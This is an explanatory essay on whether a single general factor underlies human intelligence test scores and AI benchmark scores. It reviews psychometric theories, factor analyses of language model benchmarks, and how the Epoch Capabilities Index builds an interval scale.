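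Jensen pointed to evidence against the idea that tests correlate because they draw on shared pieces. Repeating a list of digits forward and repeating it backward must use many of the same abilities, yet these two tests correlate less with each other than vocabulary does with copying block patterns. Brain damage can also destroy one ability while sparing others that normally correlate with it, which should not happen if they share many parts. Scores generated by Thomson's random version also fit a single factor better than real scores do, because real tests form groups such as verbal and spatial. These are good reasons to doubt that random sampling describes the mind, but a good one-factor fit still does not show that the scores have a single cause.

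### Abilities that help or limit each other

Another explanation is that abilities are unrelated in early childhood and become correlated as they help one another develop. A better memory, for example, may help a child learn better strategies, which may in turn help the child make better use of memory. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes this process with equations that biologists use for species in an ecosystem.

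In their model each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Each has its own limit, perhaps set by biology, and the limits are uncorrelated. In the main simulation there are 16 abilities, and growth stops when:

ability = its own limit + 0.05 × the sum of the other 15 abilities

If every limit is 3, every ability ends at 12, because the other fifteen, at 12 each, add 0.05 × 180, or 9. When the limits vary independently from person to person, the equations give a correlation of 0.51 between any two abilities. The simulated scores of 1,000 people also correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Without the mutual help, the correlations were close to zero. When the links were stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the simulation produced four group factors as well as a general one.

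This model, which van der Maas and colleagues call mutualism, also fits some evidence about development. Test performance in the first three years of life hardly predicts performance at 18, but by later childhood the correlation is high. In the model, early scores depend largely on starting points that have no effect on the final level. A theory of *g* could also explain this evidence if infant tests measured *g* badly.

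In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway returned to Thomson's idea with process overlap theory, which identifies the shared pieces. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues explain in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) that most test questions require a combination of attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and verbal, spatial or other specialized skills. Many tests use the attention processes, but no single process is necessary for every question.

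The theory assumes that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another, so the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of meeting each demand. If someone has a 50% chance of meeting a puzzle's demands on attention and a 90% chance of meeting its spatial demands, the chance of solving it is 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%. Weak attention therefore lowers scores on many kinds of test. Because verbal tests also share verbal skills and spatial tests share spatial ones, the theory explains the hierarchy that Thomson's version lacked. But Conway and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established which attention processes matter or how they are related.

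### Is *g* a statistical myth?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi brought the case against *g* to a wide audience in his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). The essay mainly argues that the usual statistical evidence for *g* does not show that a general ability exists. Some steps of the argument are stronger than others.

If all the correlations between tests are positive, factor analysis will find a general factor. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* accepts this mathematical point. Shalizi argued that a large general factor is unremarkable, because its size mostly reflects how high the correlations are. When he generated random positive correlations among five variables, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. When he kept the correlations below 0.5, the average was 29%. A factor can also describe much of the variance without accounting for the correlations. In Shalizi's first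 example, one factor described 56% of the variance but failed a test of whether it could account for them.

Shalizi has less support for his claim that the correlations are positive because psychologists design tests that way. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* lists several batteries whose designers tried to measure independent abilities and got positive correlations anyway. In a study of twins and their relatives, all 861 correlations among 42 tests from three separately developed batteries were positive. Shalizi himself wrote that almost any set of mental tests will correlate positively.

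The strength of the correlations depends on who takes the tests. In 1964, J. P. Guilford reported that up to a quarter of the correlations in studies of mostly university students were indistinguishable from zero. Selecting people of similar ability lowers correlations. In one of Shalizi's artificial data sets, a correlation of 0.24 fell to 0.02 among people who scored above 120 on one test, where the average was 100. A later reanalysis of Guilford's data corrected for this selection effect and other distortions and found only positive correlations.

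Shalizi's central claim is that a positive manifold, and even a perfect one-factor fit, can arise without a common cause. He simulated 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, and a single factor described 48% of the variance and passed a standard test of fit. Jensen's evidence about digits and brain damage makes this mechanism unlikely, but one counterexample is enough to establish the logical point, and mutualism provides another.

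Shalizi also complained that researchers look for patterns in correlations when they should test specific models. But many have used confirmatory factor analysis, which specifies the factors in advance and checks whether the data fit. That method cannot distinguish between theories that predict the same correlations. *Measuring mental capacity* describes modern versions of Thomson's and Spearman's models as "statistically indistinguishable," although the models imply very different things about the brain.

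Genetic evidence does not settle whether there is a single general ability either. Shalizi noted that height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is too, though the sum means nothing. His critic replied that the genetic influences on different mental abilities are almost perfectly correlated. This is a better argument than heritability alone, because if Thomson's small abilities were equally heritable, the genetic correlation between two tests would be only about 0.5, the same as the correlation between their scores. But genes that affect many separate parts of the brain could produce a high genetic correlation without a general ability.

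Shalizi was wrong to write that nobody had made a case for *g* except from factor analysis. Much of Jensen's nearly 700-page book from 1998 is about reaction times, genetics, the brain and practical prediction. However, as van der Maas and colleagues point out, psychologists have not agreed on any one of the proposed causes of *g*, such as mental speed, working memory or brain size. Shalizi accepts in his essay that a general ability may exist, so calling *g* a "myth" goes further than his argument supports.

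### What general scores predict

General test scores are useful for predicting later results, whatever explains them. In a large British study by Ian Deary and colleagues, *g* at age 11 accounted for about 59% of the variance in national exam results five years later in mathematics and about 18% in art and design. Verbal ability accounted for only another 2.2% on average once *g* was known.

Studies of US Air Force personnel in the 1990s found that *g* was the best predictor of success in training and on the job, and that tests tailored to each specialty added little. The *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* concludes, however, that more specific scores improve long-term forecasts beyond what *g* provides.

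The fact that a score predicts outcomes is weak evidence that it reflects a single cause. Shalizi suggested combining intelligence, physical fitness and attractiveness into one score. The combined score would probably predict success in life better than intelligence alone, but nobody would take this as proof of a single underlying trait.

A stronger argument for *g* is that different batteries seem to measure the same thing. Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each of the three batteries in the twin study and could not distinguish the three factors statistically. They later got the same result with five batteries in another group. These findings are evidence against Shalizi's claim that factors from different batteries would agree only "by sheer luck."

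Thomson's theory that each test draws on many separate abilities also predicts that *g* factors from different test batteries will agree, so their agreement is not evidence against him, though *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* presents it that way. Suppose two batteries each have ten tests, and every test draws at random on half of the same 1,000 abilities. Any two tests then correlate at about 0.5, so the total scores on the two batteries correlate at about (100 × 0.5)/(10 + 90 × 0.5), or 0.91. The underlying factors correlate almost perfectly, because both measure the sum of the 1,000 abilities. Agreement between batteries shows that *g* does not just result from one choice of tests, but it cannot show whether *g* is one ability or the sum of many.

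### A cause or a summary

Spearman and Jensen theorized that *g* causes test scores, while other theories treat it as a summary of them. Thomson, whom Tredoux quotes, wrote in 1950 that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index, but that *g* could still be useful and influential. Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?*, likewise treat IQ as an index built from specific abilities.

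Shalizi's class exercise reduces ten features of cars to two components, the first of which mostly measures size. Large cars tend to have large engines, long wheelbases and poor gas mileage, so the component is informative, but it does not cause any of these features. *p a statistical myth* objects that Shalizi's argument would make gas pressure a myth too. Pressure is real, and it does summarize the motion of countless molecules. But physicists can change the pressure in a vessel and watch the force on every piston change in proportion, and they can explain why one number is enough. Psychologists have no comparable way to change *g* and no agreed explanation of it.

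The theories therefore differ most clearly in what they imply about changing an ability.

| Theory | Why scores correlate | Effect of improving one part |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Every test uses it | More general ability raises every score, but practicing one specific skill raises only the scores that use it |
| Many small abilities | Tests share some of them | Each improvement slightly raises the scores on the tests that use that ability |
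| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Raising one ability's limit eventually raises all the others |
| Process overlap | Tests share attention processes | Better attention helps most where it was the weak point |

In the mutualism simulation, for example, raising the limit on one ability by 1 point raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by 0.19.

If *g* is a cause and psychologists can identify it, they can work out which new tasks will depend on it and expect an improvement in *g* to carry over to all of them. If it is a summary, they can still use it to describe people and predict their results, as long as the people and tasks resemble those in the original data. They would have to check separately whether it predicts results on a new kind of task, and raising the total score might not improve anything else. Practice, for example, can raise a person's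 total score without the broader improvement that a higher score would normally indicate. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites research in which people who retook intelligence tests improved most on the tests with the lowest loadings on *g*. It also cites research in which training working memory brought short-term gains on the trained skills but not on other abilities.

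## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the same is true of people taking mental tests. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. With correlations this high, factor analysis is bound to yield a large general factor.

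As with people, that factor could be a single ability or a summary of many. Benchmark scores also raise problems that human test scores mostly do not, because one table may include systems released six years apart, systems more than a hundred times as large as others, and many lightly modified copies of the same system.

### Studies of 29 to 4,395 systems

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 systems on 12 tests and found that one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. This factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a system learns in training. Ilić and Gignac described the factor as achievement rather than intelligence, because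 they found little evidence that the systems could solve unfamiliar problems.

Two later studies use data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested freely downloadable systems until March 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzes the scores of 4,395 of these systems on 19 kinds of task from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses answers to individual questions from six benchmarks.

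Artificial Analysis also tests commercial systems, and two more studies use its scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzes 156 systems on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a snapshot of the site from July 6, 2026, in which 96 configurations had scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks. A configuration is one system at one reasoning setting, so the same system can appear more than once.

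In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 systems, mostly from developers' own reports, but only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Study | Systems | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors |
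| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor with about 66% of all variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | First component with about half of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 kinds of task | First of five factors with 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | First component with 90% of all variance |
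| Hardy and colleagues | More than 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | A general factor and one for each benchmark |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | First component with 79% of all variance |

### Why the results differ

Some of these percentages are shares of all the variance in the scores, while others are shares of only the variance that the tests have in common. Suppose a general factor accounts for 60% of all the variance, two narrower factors account for 10% each, and the remaining 20% is unique to individual tests. The general factor then accounts for 60/80, or 75%, of the common variance. Haznitrama and colleagues report 75% of all the variance, while Kearns reports 72% of the common variance, so the first result is stronger even though the numbers are similar.

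Zhu extracted three factors and found that the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. The usual test, parallel analysis, supported only one factor. It keeps a factor only if that factor accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size, and Zhu's second factor accounted for much less. Zhu extracted three anyway because a single factor accounts for 100% of the shared variance by definition, which would have made the figure meaningless.

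The number of factors also depends on the sample and the rule used to decide how many to keep. Parallel analysis supported one factor for Krakauer and for Haznitrama and colleagues but five for Kearns, whose much larger sample could reveal smaller factors. Zhu's data would support four factors instead of three under another common criterion. Zhu also cites a study of 60 systems on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors using looser rules. As with human tests, there may still be a general factor if the separate factors are correlated. After Zhu adjusted for release date, two of the correlations among the three factors were 0.67 and 0.72.

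Zhu's benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. At that level, the formula in the previous section predicts that the first component will explain 81% of the variance, and it actually explained 79%. Epoch AI's lower figure of about half comes from a more varied set of benchmarks, including tests of video understanding and operating a computer. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from those of similar systems, which makes the exact share hard to interpret.

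### Comparing rival structures

Hardy and colleagues set six possible structures against one another. In the one they preferred, called a bifactor model, every answer depends on a general ability and on an ability specific to that benchmark:

log odds (correct answer) = a × general ability + b × benchmark-specific ability − difficulty

The numbers *a* and *b* vary from question to question, and the specific abilities are unrelated to the general one and to each other. The researchers repeatedly sampled questions, fitted each structure, and checked how well it reproduced the correlations between questions. They also checked how well it predicted answers they had set aside, using the probability that a correct answer would receive a higher prediction than an incorrect one, which is 0.50 for guessing.

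| Structure | Error in reproducing correlations | Accuracy on answers set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Correlated factors, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor acting through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

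The last structure fitted the correlations best but predicted new answers badly, which suggests it was fitting noise. A single general factor did worse than the preferred structure on both measures. But the structure in the fourth row did almost as well as the preferred one, so the results favor a general factor combined with narrower ones but don't show exactly how they are connected.

The narrower factors also do not clearly correspond to the abilities the benchmarks are named for. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Some pairs of questions from different benchmarks also remained correlated under every structure, perhaps because they share a format or another feature that has little to do with the intended skill.

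### Newer systems are better at everything

A general factor can appear even if abilities are unrelated among systems of the same age. Suppose half of the systems in a table average 30% on both coding and mathematics, and the other half, released a year later, average 60% on both. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. The correlation across all the systems is 0.69, because the newer ones tend to score higher on both tests.

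One remedy is to subtract the trend over time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analyzed how far each system was above or below it. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After the adjustment, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. Systems that scored unusually well on one benchmark for their release date therefore tended to score unusually well on the others too.

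In Zhu's data, the same kind of adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each system, the share fell by 24 points.

These adjustments may remove too much. If developers have steadily improved one general ability, subtracting the trend over time removes much of that ability's effect along with everything else that changed. The remaining variation can show whether scores are correlated among systems of similar age, but not why newer systems are better.

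The other remedy is to analyze systems from a single period. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks: MMLU for academic knowledge, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval for code.

| Period | Systems | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

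The last period begins with the arrival of systems trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that these systems have strengths the older ones lacked, so one factor no longer describes them all as well. But four systems are far too few to test this, and Krakauer acknowledges that the last period cannot be tested statistically. Even if four systems had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average. The 64% is therefore compatible with either no general factor or a strong one obscured by a few unusual scores.

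The evidence for the middle two periods is better. With GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, added as a fifth benchmark, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in the earlier period and 77% in the later one. Parallel analysis supported a general factor in both, although each period included only seven systems. Improvement in newer systems cannot explain most of the correlation within such short periods.

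According to Krakauer, the figure fell from 92% to 77% because companies were specializing. Another possible cause is that average scores rose from 59% to 80%. As systems approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink, and chance and faulty questions account for more of the remaining variance. With seven systems in each period, one or two could also have a large effect on the result.

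Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs between abilities. After subtracting the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations, because a system that scores above its overall level on one test must score below it on others. With five equally correlated tests, the average would be exactly −0.25 even if no ability came at the expense of another. The correlations adjusted for release date are a better guide, and they range from 0.47 to 0.90.

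### Size and computing power

Larger systems tend to do better on most benchmarks, so size could also make scores correlate. To remove its effect, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against number of parameters for each kind of task, then compared how far systems were above or below the curves. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for only part of it.

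Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size. Kearns bases this on a second analysis, which both added size to the statistical model and replaced percentage scores with log odds, adjusted for guessing. Log odds give more weight to improvements near the top of the scale: going from 90% to 95% counts for almost twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. The second analysis found two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one with 72%.

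However, Kearns also tried the log odds without adding size, and the first two factors' shares were 41% and 37%. Changing the scale was therefore enough to split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. The effect of the scale also varies between studies. When Zhu used log odds, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%.

For each kind of task, Kearns also tried to predict the top fifth of scores after fitting the predictions to the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 using only size, measured by the number of parameters, and 1.47 using principal components of the scores on the other 18 tasks. Scores on other tasks therefore contain a good deal of information that the number of parameters does not, which counts against the idea that size explains everything.

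Hardy and colleagues estimated the effect of size on the general and specific abilities separately, controlling for how each system had been trained and who had submitted it. Size strongly predicted the general ability. It had little effect on most of the specific abilities, but it did affect the one specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge.

The number of parameters is an incomplete measure, because a small system can receive more training than a large one. Computing power used in training would be a better measure, but leading companies rarely publish it. Zhu found figures for 58 systems. Among these, adjusting for release date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, and adjusting for both date and computing power lowered it by 9.3. Adding computing power did not weaken the factor further, but the sample is small, and newer systems use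 more computing power, so the two measures overlap.

Even a perfect control for model size would not determine why benchmark scores correlate. Size might improve many unrelated abilities at once, or it might improve a general ability on which many tasks depend. Either way, the correlations would fall by the same amount when size is held constant.

### Shared data and shared goals

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If every company trains on nearly the same mix of subjects, more or better training will raise the same scores together, even if learning one subject does not help with another. Krakauer raises this possibility but has no data on what the systems learned from. A direct test would train several systems of the same size on different mixes and check whether the gains carry over to subjects that a mix left out. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports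 a small experiment of this kind, in which gains from training on Arena data did not carry over to MMLU.

Companies also share goals, since they publish results on many of the same benchmarks and sell to customers who want one system for many purposes. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the general factor, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but companies improve them all because their customers demand it.

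Besides the general factor, Epoch AI's analysis found a weaker second component, which is one piece of evidence for the second explanation. This component has positive weights for benchmarks of computer use and office work, and negative weights for video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five systems that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

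A system that scores high on this dimension is better at computer work than at vision and mathematics, given its general level, but not necessarily better overall. Epoch AI interprets this to mean that Anthropic concentrated on coding and on systems that act independently, and that this work did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Filling in missing scores from the most similar system, which is often from the same company, may also have exaggerated it. Narrower abilities can exist alongside a general one, as they appear to in people. The pattern shows that companies' systems have different profiles, but Epoch AI itself considers it weak evidence about how far skills carry over.

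Hardy and colleagues found larger differences related to training. Systems trained to follow instructions in a chat scored much higher on the ability specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following, and lower on the ability specific to MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories. Developers chose how to train their systems, so other differences between the systems could be responsible. Still, the result is hard to explain if training can only raise or lower one general ability.

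Comparing systems from the same company would help, since they are more likely to have similar data and goals. If strengths in coding and mathematics were still correlated among one company's systems of the same age, differences between companies could not be the reason. None of the studies in the table reports such correlations. Hardy and colleagues come closest by allowing for differences between the people and organizations that submitted systems. These differences accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores.

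Epoch AI suggests another test, which is to measure something unusual that companies have not trained for and see whether it correlates with the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders because they do not know what a system has seen in training. The tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted from neuropsychology come closer to this. In one, a system has to find hidden tokens by opening boxes without wasting moves. In another, it has to work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when the rule changes. The third consists of pattern puzzles like those in intelligence tests.

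Across ten systems, the average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, so the general factor extends to some tasks that companies probably did not prioritize. But the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, though with ten systems the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Even so, a factor found in one set of tests may not predict performance on a different kind of test.

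### Duplicate tests and related systems

Similar benchmarks can produce a large factor that is not general. Suppose a set of ten tests includes eight in mathematics, which all correlate at 0.8 with each other, and two in writing, which do not correlate with any other test. The first principal component accounts for 66% of the variance but is unrelated to the writing scores. A reader who saw only the percentage might mistake mathematical ability for general ability.

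Checking each test's correlation with the factor shows whether this problem is present. In Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, all ten correlations were above 0.76, so no benchmark was unrelated to the factor. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, which near-duplicates cannot explain.

Duplicates remain a problem for claims about narrower abilities. Zhu tested whether four benchmarks based on paid work and multi-step tasks, such as handling banking requests, measure something that the other 11 benchmarks do not. The four did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. Yet three factors fitted to the other 11 predicted each of the four slightly better than a plain average did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. This was true with linear methods, which predicted best, but the average did better with methods based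 on decision trees.

Two of the 12 benchmarks were versions of Terminal-Bench, and two others came from the same family of customer-service tests. When Zhu predicted scores on one of these four, the predictors still included the other benchmark in its pair. Zhu did not run the stricter test of leaving out all four work-related benchmarks together.

Many of the 4,576 systems on the leaderboard that Kearns used are modified or merged versions of others, and the full set includes only 64 basic designs. Treating all the systems as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and gives popular designs more influence on the factors.

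When Zhu kept only one configuration of each system, the first factor's share of the shared variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, so including several configurations of a system does not necessarily make the general factor look larger. Changing a system's reasoning setting may affect some benchmark scores more than others, which would weaken the correlations between benchmarks.

### Why leading systems can differ despite a large general factor

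A general factor can account for nearly all the variance in scores among hundreds of systems and still reveal little about how the best ones rank. Leading systems have similar general ability, so their ranking depends more on their specific strengths and weaknesses. In the following example, a system's score on each of ten tests is the sum of its general ability and a specific ability for that test. Specific abilities vary as much among the leaders as among all the systems, but general ability varies much less.

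| | All systems | Leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general ability | 10 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation of each specific ability | 3 points | 3 points |
| Correlation between two tests | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| First component's share of the variance | 93% | 38% |
| Chance that the system with lower general ability wins on a given test, if the two are one standard deviation apart | 1% | 32% |

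Psychologists call this effect range restriction. It explains why both sides of the argument over general ability can cite real evidence. A system from 2026 is better than one from 2020 at nearly everything, but two leading systems may each be better than the other at half of the tasks.

The choice of systems affects how strongly benchmark scores correlate, as an example from Epoch AI illustrates. The research organization METR measures the length of task that systems can complete, and Epoch AI's scores for this measure cover systems from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Systems that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only systems released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other tests. In a separate article, Epoch AI warns that a high correlation over a long period can hide real differences between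 current systems on the same benchmark.

Zhu predicted systems' scores on a work-related benchmark from their averages on the others. The predictions explained 77% of the variance, but the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If two systems' predicted scores are 1.5 standard deviations apart and the errors are independent, the system with the higher prediction will score higher about 99% of the time. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, that falls to about 62%.

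Hardy and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reranked the Open LLM Leaderboard by estimated general ability instead of average score. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the systems in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 systems in the top 1% stayed in that group. Specific abilities are probably not the only reason for these changes in rank, because the estimates also took into account each system's size, how it had been trained and who had submitted it.

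The systems on that leaderboard were all open, and none is more recent than early 2025. Zhu's sample from July 2026 is closer to the current frontier because it includes only systems that Artificial Analysis had tested on several new benchmarks. But release date still explained about half of the variation in the general factor, so even this group covers a wide range of ability. Zhu recommends that buyers compare systems released at about the same time. Neither Zhu nor Krakauer had enough leading systems from a single period to estimate how strongly different abilities are correlated among such systems.

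If researchers in such a study selected only the systems with the highest average scores, a system that is weak on one test could be included only by being strong on others, which would make abilities look less related than they are. Selecting systems by release date and training budget would avoid this.

Low correlations between benchmark scores among leading systems could mean that the systems have different strengths, or that the benchmarks are too noisy to distinguish them. Running each benchmark twice with different questions would help researchers tell which. Strengths and weaknesses that appear both times are probably real. If they change, the systems may be more alike than their scores suggest.

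## Whether equal steps on a scale mean equal gains in capability

Even if one number captured everything that a set of benchmarks measures, a 10-point gain near the top of the scale might be a larger or smaller improvement than one near the bottom. People who say that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down are comparing such gains, so their claims depend on whether equal steps on the scale represent equal improvements.

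### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946, and temperature illustrates the three types that matter here. Someone without a thermometer can put cold, warm and hot water in order, which gives an ordinal scale. Numbering them 1, 2 and 50 records that order as well as 1, 2 and 3 does. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. Its zero is a convention, so water at 20 °C is not twice as hot as water at 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, and it shows that the warmer water is only 3.5% hotter.

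Types of scale differ in the conversions they allow. An ordinal scale allows any conversion that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only multiplying by a positive number. If an allowed conversion can make a true claim false, the claim depends on the choice of numbers.

Claims about pace need an interval scale but not a true zero. If a pan of water warms by 10 °C in one minute and by 20 °C in the next, it warms twice as fast in the second minute. This is also true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. With only an ordinal scale, nobody could tell whether the water was warming faster or slower.

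### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to put AI systems on an interval scale. It uses item response theory, which testing experts developed partly to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a system should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the system's capability (the number Epoch AI publishes), and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, *α*, sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

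Running the formula backwards turns scores into capability. If the slope is 1, a system's distance from the benchmark's difficulty is the natural logarithm of its odds. A score of 27% means odds of 27 to 73, whose logarithm is about −1, so the system is one unit below the difficulty. A score of 88% means odds of 88 to 12, whose logarithm is about 2, so that system is two units above the difficulty and three units above the first system. A score of 50% would be at the difficulty and 73% would be one unit above it, so a rise from 73% to 88% is the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%.

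Actual slopes vary between benchmarks. WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A system has to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, since none of them is known in advance. Its Bayesian method combines weak starting assumptions with the data to produce a range of plausible values for each unknown, including how noisy each benchmark is. The only data are the scores, so a system's age, maker and training budget have no direct influence. To be included, a system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the benchmarks are adjusted to a common range.

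Most systems have taken only some of the benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain how the original version of the method linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 systems through their overlaps. Suppose system X scores 27% on an easy benchmark and system Y scores 88%, while on a hard benchmark Y scores 27% and system Z scores 88%. If both slopes are 1, Y is three units above X and Z is three units above Y, so Z is six units above X even though the two have no benchmark in common. The easy benchmark alone could not have shown this reliably, because Z would have scored about 99% on it.

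The slopes also come from overlaps. If two systems are twice as far apart in log odds on one benchmark as on another, the first benchmark's slope is twice as steep.

As with Elo ratings, the formula does not determine the zero point. It does not determine the unit either, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale. The table shows some of the scores that Epoch AI used in an analysis of data from September 1, 2026.

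| System | Release | Index | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

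Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* later ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Sol's score had risen about a point since September under the same name, because each new result affects the whole fit. Such shifts can reorder systems with close scores. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and slightly behind it in the September data.

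The ranges describe each system's position relative to the two fixed ones and, like Arena's margins of error, assume that the formula is right.

### Doubts about the size of the steps

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Critics argue that the scale may rank systems correctly but that the sizes of the gaps between them mean little, because the assumed curve determines those sizes, people build benchmarks to separate current systems, and a test score is not the capability anyone cares about.

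The choice of curve matters for a single benchmark. The table converts three gains in score into gains in capability using three S-shaped curves: the logistic curve, one derived from the bell curve, and a lopsided one that approaches 100% more abruptly than it approaches 0%. For each curve, the rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as a capability gain of 1.

| Gain in score | Logistic | From the bell curve | Lopsided |
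|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 88% to 99% | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

On the logistic curve, the last step is more than twice as large as the first, but on the lopsided curve the two are about equal. The objection is weaker against an index built from dozens of overlapping benchmarks, because a system that scores near the top of one benchmark usually scores in the middle of another. If the benchmarks' difficulties are spread evenly, using another curve would change the gaps between neighboring systems more than it would change the long-run trend.

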